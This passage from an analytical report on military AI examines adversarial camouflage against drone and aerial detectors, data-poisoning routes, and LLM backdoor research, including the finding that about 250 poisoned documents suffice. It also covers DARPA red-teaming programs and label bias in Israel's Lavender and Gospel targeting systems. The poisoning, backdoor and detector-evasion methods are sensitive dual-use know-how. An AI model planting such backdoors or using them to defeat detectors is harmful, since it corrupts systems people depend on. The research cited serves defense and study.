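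Eight attempts are too few to show how bad the detector was. If each Marine had independently faced a 31 percent chance of detection, all eight would still have got through in about one test in 20. Some of them worked in pairs, so there were fewer than eight independent attempts and the uncertainty is larger. Root's account also omits how often the system detected someone who simply walked up to it that day. Distribution shift is the natural explanation, but without that comparison, it is also possible that the detector was poor in general. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do by 2023.

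### Printed patterns against aerial detectors

Researchers call a pattern adversarial if software has optimized it to make a model fail. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) proposed such patterns as an alternative to camouflage nets for hiding parked planes. A pattern that is obvious to the human eye can still conceal a plane if analysts look only at what the detector forwards. However, the team tested the patterns only digitally, adding them to image files without printing or photographing them.

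For *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen and colleagues printed patterns, placed them on or around three cars, and filmed the cars from overhead in a side street and a car park. The roof patterns measured about 1.2 by 0.8 meters. The team compared the detector's scores for each car with and without its pattern.

Average scores fell by 25 to 80 percent. The white car's score fell by 25 percent in the sunny car park and by 80 percent in the shade on the side street. On the side street, patterns on the ground around a car worked better than roof patterns in the digital trial but worse in the physical one. Digital results therefore don't reliably predict even which pattern will work best outdoors.

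The with-and-without comparison makes it fairly certain that the printed sheets lowered the scores, but it is less clear how much of the drop came from their design. In the digital trials, sheets of random colors lowered scores by 22 to 51 percent, compared with 71 to 88 percent for the best optimized patterns, so even an unoptimized sheet has some effect. Du and colleagues didn't film printed random sheets outdoors, which would have separated the effect of the design from the effect of having any sheet on the roof.

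They also designed the patterns with full access to the detector, which an army would try to keep secret. To test an attacker with less access, Wang and colleagues designed a pattern against a detector that had not been trained on pictures of the side street, then tried it on a copy they had fine-tuned on 780 pictures from there. The copy's confidence fell from 0.96 to 0.36. With access to the copy, they could lower it to 0.14. An army that fine-tunes a publicly available detector may therefore inherit much of its weakness. When the team tried the same pattern on a much smaller detector of a newer type, confidence fell only from 0.66 to 0.55. Using a network unfamiliar to the attacker may protect better than fine-tuning a familiar one, but this evidence comes from only one pair of networks.

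A field army would also have difficulty using adversarial patterns. According to *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), many published patterns stand out to people, look very different from established camouflage, or need colors that real pigments and textiles cannot easily reproduce.

### Tires, silhouettes and stripes in Ukraine

In August 2023, satellite pictures showed Russian Tu-95 bombers at Engels-2, an air base some 300 miles from Ukraine, with tires spread over their wings and fuselages. Some observers thought the tires were meant to physically shield the bombers from drones. The magazine The War Zone argued that Russia wanted to confuse missiles that find their target by comparing infrared images with a stored library. The timing fits that explanation, because Ukraine had recently received cruise missiles with infrared imaging seekers and was reportedly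 also using a Ukrainian-made missile with such a seeker.

A year later, The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* presented the magazine's explanation as confirmed. Its evidence was a remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, that many computer vision models have trouble recognizing a plane from above once there are tires on its wings. The quoted remark is informative about the models, but it doesn't mention Russia's intentions or any missile that missed. A seeker that compares images with a library also doesn't have to contain a trained network. The tires were probably meant to deceive, but the public evidence doesn't show whether they deceived anything, let alone a trained model.

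A decoy lowers a detector's precision and may attract a weapon, whereas tires or paint on a real target lower the detector's recall. Russia painted outlines of Tu-95s on the tarmac at Engels-2 and the outline of a submarine, with a fake sail structure, at a naval base. The War Zone again infers the purpose from the appearance. Ukraine has used decoys more than Russia has. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said that an inflatable F-35 would convince nobody and that decoys would have to imitate a real aircraft's signature and its daily pattern of activity.

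In late May 2026, Russian trucks began to appear with bold white stripes or leaf-like swirls over their dark green paint. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) compares the patterns to the "dazzle" paint of First World War ships, which made a ship's course and speed hard to judge through a periscope. The purpose of the paint is better documented than that of the tires. Russian military bloggers described it as a measure against drones with AI-assisted targeting, and one named the Hornet, a US-made drone that uses such targeting in the last phase of flight. This is not an official explanation, but the stripes make little sense as camouflage against people because they make the trucks more conspicuous.

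It is unknown whether the zebra stripes painted on Russian trucks confuse drone software. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas said, in UT Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), that the paint makes the trucks look unlike the classifier's training images. One of the Russian bloggers doubted that it would affect modern algorithms. A Ukrainian drone commander, Major Mykola Kolesnyk, said it would not prevent strikes, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's "Zebra" Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says*. Kolesnyk has an interest in saying so, and a strike by a human pilot would not show that the software had recognized the truck. Settling the question would require comparing how often the same drones lock on to striped and plain trucks on the same roads.

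Nobody is reported to have optimized the stripes against a particular model, so they resemble Du and colleagues' random sheets more than their optimized ones. In the printed-pattern trials, the random sheets lowered the scores by much less than the optimized sheets did, so the stripes may also have a smaller effect. However, the stripes cover the whole truck, including the wheels, and may disturb its outline more than a sheet on a roof would.

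### Why battlefield data is exposed to poisoning

To deceive a model in use, an enemy has to fool its sensor at that moment, but it can poison the training data months earlier. It has many opportunities to do so because it helps produce much of the data. The following examples are possible routes, not known incidents. Soldiers could say false things on a radio channel that they know the other side intercepts. People posing as local civilians could send invented sightings to a reporting chatbot. Owners could leave misleading files on computers that are later captured, and training sets collected from social media could include doctored clips. Even a physical decoy could poison a dataset if a labeler mistakes it for a real tank.

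A backdoor is more dangerous than random false reports, which mainly add noise. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase, and then does what the attacker wants. Held-out test data normally doesn't contain the trigger, so the model passes its tests.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the long-held assumption that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make very large models hard to poison. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. The backdoor was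 meant to be harmless, only making the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.00016 percent. One plausible reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more does little to correct what the model has learned about it. Larger models also learn more from each example.

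Armed forces rarely pretrain a language model from scratch, so the study's fine-tuning experiments are closer to their situation. In these experiments, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when Souly and colleagues increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. An army therefore cannot make a few hundred bad records harmless by adding many good ones.

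Further training on clean text gradually weakened one of the study's backdoors, and the team did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the safety training that developers normally apply afterwards. The backdoors also produced simple behaviors: gibberish, a switch from English to German, and compliance with a forbidden request. A backdoor that subtly altered a staff assessment might need more examples, or might fail.

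### Does the result apply to images?

The figure of 250 comes from language models and can't be assumed to hold for a drone's image detector. Image detectors can have backdoors too, and *AutoDetect* (2025) proposes a method for finding poisoned data in military object detection. But the conditions differ from those for language models in at least three ways.

An attacker who writes a poisoned document for a language model supplies both the trigger and the response. A detector's training labels, however, usually come from the army's own labelers, so an enemy who only supplies footage must also deceive the labelers or get access to the labeling. Crowd-sourced material that arrives already labeled is more vulnerable.

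Unlike a phrase, a visual trigger also changes with distance, angle and light, which could raise the number of examples an attacker needs. Military image collections are also small. Among Project Maven's first 150,000 labeled images, 250 poisoned images would have made up 0.17 percent, about a thousand times the share in the training data of the study's largest language models, so human reviewers would have had a better chance of noticing them. The risk to detectors therefore has to be measured separately, though these differences do not make detectors safe.

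### Defenses and their measured limits

Adding a different type of sensor is the most obvious defense against paint. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, said that dazzle paint would offer very little protection against a drone that relies mainly on thermal imaging, because engines stay warm under any pattern. Nick Reynolds of the British defense institute RUSI cautioned that much depends on how a drone combines its cameras and on whether the paint itself reduces the truck's heat signature. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*, which carries a France 24 report, quotes both. The tires at Engels-2 may originally have been meant to counter infrared seekers.

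Any rule for combining a drone's sensors can be exploited. In a hypothetical example, a camera recognizes 40 percent of striped trucks, a thermal sensor recognizes 80 percent, and their errors are independent. If either sensor can trigger an alert, the system finds 88 percent of the trucks, but a decoy has to fool only one sensor. If both must agree, a decoy has to fool both, but the system finds only 32 percent of the real trucks.

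Another defense is to train on the deception. Humphreys estimated that a classifier would need thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles, after which Russia could change the paint. Moore made the same point about the tires, saying that six months of retraining would gain very little if the enemy then put something else on the wings. Moore wanted users near the front to be able to label new images and start retraining themselves. Marijan also warned that a model trained too hard on stripes might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle, while Newdick pointed out that a drone could learn to target the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them.

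Images of camouflaged vehicles are scarce, even for well-known types. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) uses ordinary photographs of 15 kinds of military vehicle but camouflaged ones of only seven. Six of those seven have a similar turret, barrel, hull and tracks. In close-up photographs the vehicles usually remain visible under their nets or branches, so the main danger is that the detector finds the vehicle but misidentifies its type.

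Wang and colleagues tried to make a detector more robust without examples of the enemy's patterns. In one phase of training they blacked out everything outside the labeled boxes, so the network had to learn from the cars and not the street. They also put random patterns on the cars. The table gives the average confidence for real cars on the side street.

| Pattern on the car roof | Ordinary fine-tuning | Training with the defense |
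|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Digital, designed against the original detector | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Digital, designed against the detector under test | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Printed, designed against the original detector | 0.38 | 0.75 |

The gain is large, and the loss on ordinary pictures is small. But when the team varied the method of attack, the defended detector's confidence fell as low as 0.48, just under the usual threshold. Motion blur also lowered its confidence, which averaged 0.65 on blurred pictures of cars without patterns, compared with 0.95 for ordinary fine-tuning. That is a serious weakness for a camera on a fast drone. The blackout phase alone produced many false alarms, and the team had to mix the original pictures back in to remove them.

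Defenses that look for a suspicious pattern and cover it up also suffer from distribution shift, and have done worse on datasets they weren't trained on. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) evaluated two of these programs on street scenes. Both did well on the dataset they were trained on. On other datasets, one often missed the pattern or blacked out buildings instead. The other's average precision at finding patterns fell by half, or by 80 percent when the boxes it drew had to match the patterns' positions more closely.

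The basic precaution against poisoning is to record who made each item, on which device, who labeled it and which models were trained on it. If a source turns out to be false, engineers can remove everything that came from it and retrain the affected models. However, these records cannot establish that the content is true, since genuine footage of a decoy or a real intercept of a staged conversation also has a flawless record. Inspecting the content has limits too. Souly and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model learned a response to a secret prompt although neither appeared in its training text.

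### GARD and SABER

DARPA has run two programs on these problems. It announced the first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), in February 2019. DARPA (2019) cited an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit. According to DARPA's *GARD*, existing defenses tended to work only against particular attacks, and the program was to develop defenses against broad categories of attack. The program produced public tools, including a testbed for comparing defenses and a dataset for studying physical patterns.

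In March 2024 DARPA's Matt Turek said the agency had given some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for the program for fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending. Turek called the defenses state-of-the-art but gave no figures for how well they protect a military system. The weak results of the two pattern finders in 2025 suggest that defenses were still too narrow after the program ended.

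The successor, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), tests whole systems in the field. DARPA's *SABER* bases the program on the premise that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the risks to battlefield systems remain largely unknown. Most experiments took place under well-controlled conditions. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) adds that researchers in the laboratory have complete control over the data and access to the model.

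SABER is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy and attacks a system to expose its weaknesses. The 24-month schedule includes four months of planning, nine months of exercises against uncrewed ground vehicles, and then a similar period against drones, according to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. Program manager Nathaniel Bastian told the magazine that earlier work had focused too much on the model. The enemy may also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the pipeline that supplies training data. In May 2026 the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million SABER contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

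The program covers only discriminative AI, meaning models that classify or detect things, according to DARPA's answer to a question about language models in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). It therefore excludes backdoors of the kind that Souly and colleagues planted in language models.

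## Israeli targeting systems and the labeling of people, 2021–2025

Nearly all the labels described so far name visible objects. If two labelers disagree about whether a picture shows a T-72, they can zoom in on the turret or ask a specialist. "Militant" is a harder label because membership in an armed group doesn't show in a photograph. An analyst infers it from whom a person calls, where they sleep and which chat groups they have joined. Two analysts may agree on every fact in a file and still disagree about who counts as a militant.

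The label is also hard to check afterwards. A drone can return to film a burned-out tank, but after an air strike on a home, the person who could have explained the phone calls is usually dead. Prisoners are an exception. In 2025 +972 Magazine, an outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, reported that a classified Israeli army database counted only about one in four of 6,000 people arrested in Gaza as militants. Nothing links those arrests to a particular model, so the figure doesn't measure any model's accuracy, but it suggests that suspicion alone can be a weak basis for the label.

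### The Gospel and the missing rejects

The Israeli military (IDF) described its eleven-day war in Gaza in May 2021 as the first "AI war". One of its systems, Habsora or "the Gospel", proposes buildings and other fixed sites as targets. According to Just Security, Habsora analyzed intercepted signals, informants' reports, satellite images, drone video and other sources. IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean policy institute in Barcelona, reports that another system, Fire Factory, helped plan air strikes.

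Accounts differ on how many targets the systems produced. Aviv Kochavi, then head of the IDF, said that "this machine" produced 100 new targets a day, compared with the 50 a year the army had previously produced in Gaza. At that rate, it would produce about 1,100 in eleven days. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) cites press reports that put the total from the Gospel and other AI programs at around 200.

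*Gaza Conflict 2021 Assessment* (2021), from JINSA, a Washington think tank that favors close military ties with Israel, credits machine learning and human analysts together with finding targets faster and more precisely than in the 2014 war, and with reducing the overall damage. But it also says the IDF had no data to teach its algorithms what is not a target, because nobody kept a record when analysts examined a piece of intelligence and decided that it didn't point to a target. This admission is fairly credible because the assessment is otherwise so favorable. The army may have started keeping such records since 2021.

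The rejected cases would have served as negatives, or examples of non-targets. A video detector gets negatives with almost no extra labeling from the unboxed parts of labeled frames, but a building that no analyst has examined is not a confirmed non-target in the same way. Engineers can still use a random sample of buildings as negatives, because most buildings are harmless, and a model will learn from it how a rocket-launching site differs from an average house. It will learn much less about harmless places that resemble a launching site, because the sample contains few of them and no one has confirmed that they are harmless.

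Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 percent of known launching sites receive deliveries of metal pipe, compared with 1 percent of all buildings. The deliveries then look like an excellent clue, because they are 90 times as common at launching sites as at buildings in general. Now suppose the lost records would have shown such deliveries at 60 percent of the sites that analysts investigated and cleared, many of them plumbers' workshops. Among places suspicious enough to investigate, the deliveries are only 1.5 times as common at real launching sites as at cleared ones, so they hardly help to tell the two apart.

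Testing also requires negative examples. A test set made up only of known targets measures recall, the share of those targets that the program finds, so a program that flagged every building in Gaza would score 100 percent. JINSA describes a "virtuous cycle" in which the algorithms became better at finding targets as more data came in. That works only if mistakes are labeled as mistakes in the training data. If the archive keeps approved targets and drops rejected ones, a suggestion that an analyst wrongly approved is added as another example of a target.

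### What six officers reported about Lavender

*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation published in April 2024 by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, described a system that rates people. It relies mainly on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that followed Hamas's attack of October 7, 2023. All six had first-hand experience using AI to generate human targets.

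According to these officers, Lavender drew on mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Engineers trained it on information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then searched the rest of the population for the same features and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar "target machine" without naming Lavender. The machine's inputs include phone contacts, social media connections, photographs and battlefield information. Features that could raise a rating include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often.

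In earlier wars, the army had marked only senior commanders for assassination in their homes, and officers could investigate each of the few dozen names. After October 7, it extended this policy to every member of Hamas's military wing. Officers set a threshold, and anyone Lavender rated above it became a potential target. At the peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said the number changed all the time because it depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". B. said the army attacked at a lower threshold on days when it didn't have enough targets.

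About two weeks into the war, the army approved the general use of Lavender's lists after checking a sample. From then on, the officers said, nobody had to examine the intelligence behind a rating. B. spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant, mainly to confirm that the voice on the phone was male, because the armed wings have no women in their ranks. The check could not detect a man marked by mistake. Another program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a marked person entered the family home. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army permitted killing up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

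### The military's denial and its own description

In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It also denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

A longer description by the IDF (2024), *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, sets out the required steps, which do not allow approval by category. A trained analyst identifies the target, and an authorized intelligence officer must approve the identification. A person qualifies as a target only by belonging to an organized armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or by taking a direct part in hostilities. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after weighing the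 expected military advantage against the expected civilian harm from that strike.

According to this description, Habsora combines many datasets and suggests physical objects for an analyst to look into, and the analyst must independently examine the basis for each suggestion. Lavender organizes and connects existing information about members of armed groups in Gaza, and the army regularly updates and verifies its contents. The description says that neither tool may be the sole basis for a target. The IDF maintains that both make analysts better informed and reduce errors. The October 2026 update still contains these denials, a month after *NAZA* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) presented further testimony from people involved in the strikes.

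Part of the denial is hard to reconcile with an Israeli officer's public remarks. At a conference in 2023, the head of Unit 8200's AI center, identified as Colonel Yoav, described a system that finds "dangerous people" based on a list of previously incriminated ones, according to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*. Abraham, who obtained a recording, also quotes him as saying that the unit ranks the results and sets the threshold, and that people make the final decisions. So the army had a program that predicted who was dangerous, at least in 2021. The denial could still be literally true if that program and the database called Lavender are separate. Human Rights Watch (2024) concludes that the colonel described either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology.

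The IDF describes what its rules on human review require, and the officers describe what they did, so both accounts could be accurate. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the IDF doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't fully test the reports without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch sent the army detailed questions in May 2024 and had received no answer by September.

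### Learning from a list of known militants

According to Human Rights Watch, the program described in the colonel's lecture used positive-unlabeled learning. The training data consisted of a list of people the army considered militants (the positives) and a much larger unlabeled population, which was mostly civilian but also included the militants the army wanted to find. As with the Gospel in 2021, the data had no confirmed negatives.

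From such data a model can directly learn only how likely a person with certain features, x, is to be on the list. Getting from there to the likelihood that the person is a militant takes one more step:

P(militant | x) = P(on the list | x) / c

Here c is the share of all militants who are on the list. Suppose the list names 1,000 of 20,000 militants, so c is 5 percent. If 2 percent of the people with a certain pattern of phone contacts are on the list, the formula estimates that 40 percent of them are militants. But the army doesn't know how many militants there are. If there are only 10,000, c is 10 percent and the estimate drops to 20 percent.

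The formula also holds only if the list resembles a random sample of all militants, but intelligence agencies don't find people at random. B. told Abraham that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, and that this was why the army wanted the system. The known operatives in the training data were therefore probably more senior or more visible than the people Lavender was supposed to find. This selection bias could make the ratings least reliable for junior militants, who made up most of the reported 37,000.

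The war then changed what the features meant. On October 13, 2023, Israel ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza within 24 hours. Frequent changes of address, which may have been unusual before, became normal. One of Abraham's sources said that Palestinians change phones constantly in wartime, lose them or give them to relatives. If the system used the features named in the commander's book, this was a concept shift, meaning that the same behavior no longer indicated the same label. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had passed his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. In those cases, the rating may have been correct for the phone's previous user.

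### A loose definition of "Hamas operative"

Label bias would be a problem even with a representative list and a stable population. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defense workers, whom the source did not consider militants. Hamas governed Gaza, so many people with ordinary public jobs had some tie to it.

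Training a model on a rescue worker labeled "militant" raises the score for everyone with similar features. An ambulance driver or someone who repairs power lines may, like a rescue worker, make many short calls at night and travel quickly to places that have just been bombed. The source made the same point about communication profiles, saying that this choice of training data made the system more likely to select civilians when applied to the general population.

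Vague definitions also cause this kind of error in nonmilitary data. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audits a collection of 400,000 documents sorted into categories whose boundaries nobody had specified. The training and test data were mislabeled in the same way, and models trained on the collection gave wrong labels with high confidence. Programs that search for labeling errors couldn't reliably find them, because they flag labels that a trained model disagrees with and the model had learned the errors. People had to review the documents themselves. A reviewer checking the label on a suspected militant may have only the file that produced it.

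Human Rights Watch is also concerned that the training data may define "terrorist" too broadly. Israel's military has banned Palestinian human rights organizations in the West Bank as terrorist groups, and if similarly broad definitions entered the training data, the output would be biased in the same direction, though there is no direct evidence that they did. Labels for buildings can also be too broad. Intelligence analysts quoted in the press said that the Gospel's lists included "power targets", civilian structures that the army attacked to shock residents into putting pressure on Hamas. A model trained on such strikes would partly learn to select buildings for their prominence rather than their military use.

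### The check behind the 90 percent figure

According to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that the system had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases. For a sample of 400, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way, so chance is not the main problem with this result.

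The 90 percent is a precision figure, because the staff checked only people whom the system had flagged. It doesn't measure how many militants the system missed. It also depends on what the staff accepted as "affiliation". If they counted a police officer as affiliated, they scored the system as correct even though the officer might be a civilian under the law and under the IDF's own procedure. The reporting also doesn't describe what evidence the staff used. If they used the same phone records as the system, they could easily have repeated its mistakes.

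The makeup of a sample can also influence the people checking it. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers used images with known answers and varied how many belonged to the class labelers were looking for. When that share rose from 20 to 50 percent, labelers missed fewer cases but raised more false alarms. People who check a list made up entirely of suspects may likewise become more willing to confirm the next one, though the experiment didn't involve intelligence files.

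The 90 percent figure applied only to the threshold in use at the time. The list reached 37,000 people when the threshold was low, and B. said that a broader definition brought in police officers and civil defense personnel. Precision was therefore probably below 90 percent when the list was longest, which would mean that more than 3,700 people were marked wrongly.

### Few militants among many people

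The rarity of militants makes high precision difficult to reach. The following numbers are invented. A system rates one million people, of whom 2 percent, or 20,000, are militants. Its recall is 90 percent, so it flags 18,000 of them. Its false-alarm rate is 5 percent, meaning that it flags 5 percent of the people who are not militants. That sounds low, but 5 percent of 980,000 is 49,000. The list has 67,000 names, and only about 27 percent of them are correct:

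precision = 18,000 / (18,000 + 49,000) ≈ 27%

These equally invented settings show how both kinds of error move with the threshold:

| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Militants flagged | Militants missed | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 8% | 19,000 | 1,000 | 78,400 | 20% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 18,000 | 2,000 | 49,000 | 27% |
| High | 60% | 0.5% | 12,000 | 8,000 | 4,900 | 71% |

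Moving from the middle to the low threshold adds 30,400 names, of which only 1,000, or about 3 percent, belong to militants. An officer who lowers the threshold on a slow day therefore adds people who are much less likely to be militants than those already on the list, a difference that the list's overall precision does not show.

To reach 90 percent precision while finding 90 percent of the militants, the system would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.2 percent. If the group being sought were rarer, the rate would have to be even lower. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026), a paper on online content moderation, calculates that if one item in a thousand breaks a rule, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent makes about half of all detections false.

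Lavender reportedly marked 37,000 people in a population of 2.3 million. If 3,700 of them were wrongly marked, the false-alarm rate was about 0.16 percent. A system could achieve this rate partly because small children and the very old seldom resemble militants in phone data. The rate would be much higher among men who share a family, a workplace or a phone with a militant, where the errors would be concentrated.

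Label bias can make a list look more accurate than it is. Suppose that 10,000 of the 49,000 people wrongly flagged at the middle threshold are police officers and civil defense workers. If the checkers count them as militants, measured precision rises from 27 to 42 percent with no change to the list.

### The legal criticism and the claim of fewer errors

International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and take all feasible precautions to limit that harm. Bruun and Bo argue that bias in military AI can affect compliance with all three duties, especially the duty to take precautions. An army that knows its labels are skewed against some group would struggle to argue that a 20-second check meets that duty.

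Human Rights Watch objects to rating every resident. The law presumes that a person is a civilian, but doing so treats the whole population as possible targets and singles people out by calculation. The organization regards positive-unlabeled learning as inadequate for identifying lawful targets, because the criteria come from an algorithm using incomplete data, not from the law. It concludes that acting on the tools' output without enough scrutiny would violate the laws of war if civilians were harmed, though it does not class the tools as autonomous weapons.

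The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has warned about such tools in general. According to Human Rights Watch, the ICRC sees a risk that officers under pressure will rely too heavily on a machine's output, and that a faster pace will leave too little time to examine the information behind an attack.

In reply, the IDF points to the roles of the analyst, the approving officer and the commander, and argues that better access to existing intelligence prevents mistakes. This argument has some merit, because a person who searches thousands of records by hand will overlook some that would have cleared a suspect. Human judgment was also hardly neutral in the weeks after October 7. Even B., who described the minimal checks, trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

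Testing the claim would require comparing analysts' errors with and without the tools on the same suspects, and neither the IDF nor its critics have published such a comparison. RUSI accepts that AI could improve targeting but finds that the evidence from Gaza points more to speed than to accuracy. Even with a lower error rate, the number of errors can rise if many more people are marked. Analysts who wrongly marked 20 percent of 50 people by hand would make 10 mistakes, while a 10 percent error rate on a list of 37,000 would mean 3,700.

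Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, extends this argument from the number of errors to the number of attacks. Under the law, each strike is assessed separately, and each may look defensible while together they kill on an enormous scale. In 2025 +972 Magazine reported that, according to an army database, Israel believed in May of that year that it had killed some 8,900 militants. That figure implied that at least 83 percent of the dead in Gaza were civilians. The percentage doesn't measure labeling errors. If the officers' account is right, many of these civilians died beside a relative whom the army had correctly labeled as a militant, and more accurate labeling would not have saved them.

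## Ukraine's combat video becomes a shared training set, 2022–2026

Ukraine advertises its battlefield data, whereas Israel has published almost nothing about the records behind its targeting systems. In 2026 Ukraine began letting Ukrainian companies, and then allied ones, train their own models on labeled footage from the front. Other armies want this footage because drones now cause more casualties on both sides than any other weapon, as Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026) note in *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*.

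### From live feeds to an archive

Much of the footage exists because commanders wanted to watch the fighting. OCHI, a nonprofit Ukrainian system, shows them the feeds of many drone crews on one screen. Its team also stored the video as a record of the war. By December 2024 OCHI had collected 2 million hours from more than 15,000 crews and was adding five to six terabytes a day, according to The Express Tribune's *Ukraine collects 2 million hours of drone footage to train AI* (2024). OCHI's founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, said that an AI given that much video would become "something supernatural".

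The number of hours is a poor measure of how much a detector can learn. At 30 frames a second, 2 million hours contain 216 billion frames, but consecutive frames hardly differ, and a patrolling drone mostly films fields and tree lines. Developers can pretrain a network on unlabeled video, for instance by hiding part of each picture and having the network fill it in, but the network still needs labels to learn which shapes are tanks. Samuel Bendett of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out that a machine has to learn to recognize even a road or an ambush, which people do intuitively.

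The Ministry of Defence draws mainly on a different system, DELTA, which collects reports from drones, satellites, fixed cameras, scouts, allies and informants and puts them on one digital map. CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* traces its history. Aerorozvidka, a group of volunteers from the technology sector, started DELTA in 2016, and the ministry took it over in 2023. An official competitor called Dzvin never came into wide use. In 2024 DELTA's developers began adding AI that searches video and text for enemy forces in real time. By then, the volunteers' software had digitized much of the army's information, which became training data.

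The ministry attributes most of its training set to DELTA and does not mention OCHI, so OCHI's 2 million hours may not be part of the shared data.

### The Avengers detector and its 5 million frames

Avengers is the ministry's own detector and runs inside VEZHA, the part of DELTA that streams drone video. In September 2024 it was finding 12,000 enemy targets a week, Vialko reports in *Ukrainian Armed Forces identify 12,000 targets weekly using AI*. The ministry wanted it to help operators decide faster and make fewer mistakes when tired.

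The Avengers Labs platform lets other developers train models with the same kind of data. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine puts its dataset at 5 million labeled frames and lists tanks, artillery, air-defense systems, infantry and aerial targets among the objects in it. The aerial targets include reconnaissance drones and Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia flies into Ukrainian cities and power plants. The images come from daylight cameras and infrared sensors, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*.

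Five million frames is a large collection by military standards, more than 30 times what Project Maven had labeled by December 2017. As continuous video, it would last only 46 hours, but the frames are more varied than that suggests because they come from tens of thousands of flights. The number of flights and separate targets matters more than the number of frames. If there were 50,000 flights, the average would be 100 frames per flight, or about three seconds of video if the frames were consecutive.

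Steckler and Winter-Levy regard the labels as a particular strength because people with combat experience assign them. These labelers are probably better than commercial ones at telling a howitzer from a wrecked truck. But they may also share assumptions, for example about which vehicles near the front are military, and a network would learn those too.

Detailed labels also let developers select only the footage they need. Ruslan Prylypko of Aerorozvidka told the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that a company building a Shahed interceptor needs thousands of images of Shaheds from different angles, not pictures of tanks or trenches. It would also need images of birds, friendly interceptors and empty sky, or its detector could raise false alarms like those Maven raised over clouds.

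### Opening the data to companies and allies

The first shared environment was the Brave1 Dataroom, which opened in January 2026. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's program for supporting defense start-ups, built it with the US software company Palantir. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) describes a workspace where Ukrainian companies train and test their algorithms, though its headline may suggest that Palantir is training its own AI on Ukrainian secrets. Foreign companies had no access at first because the data was too sensitive.

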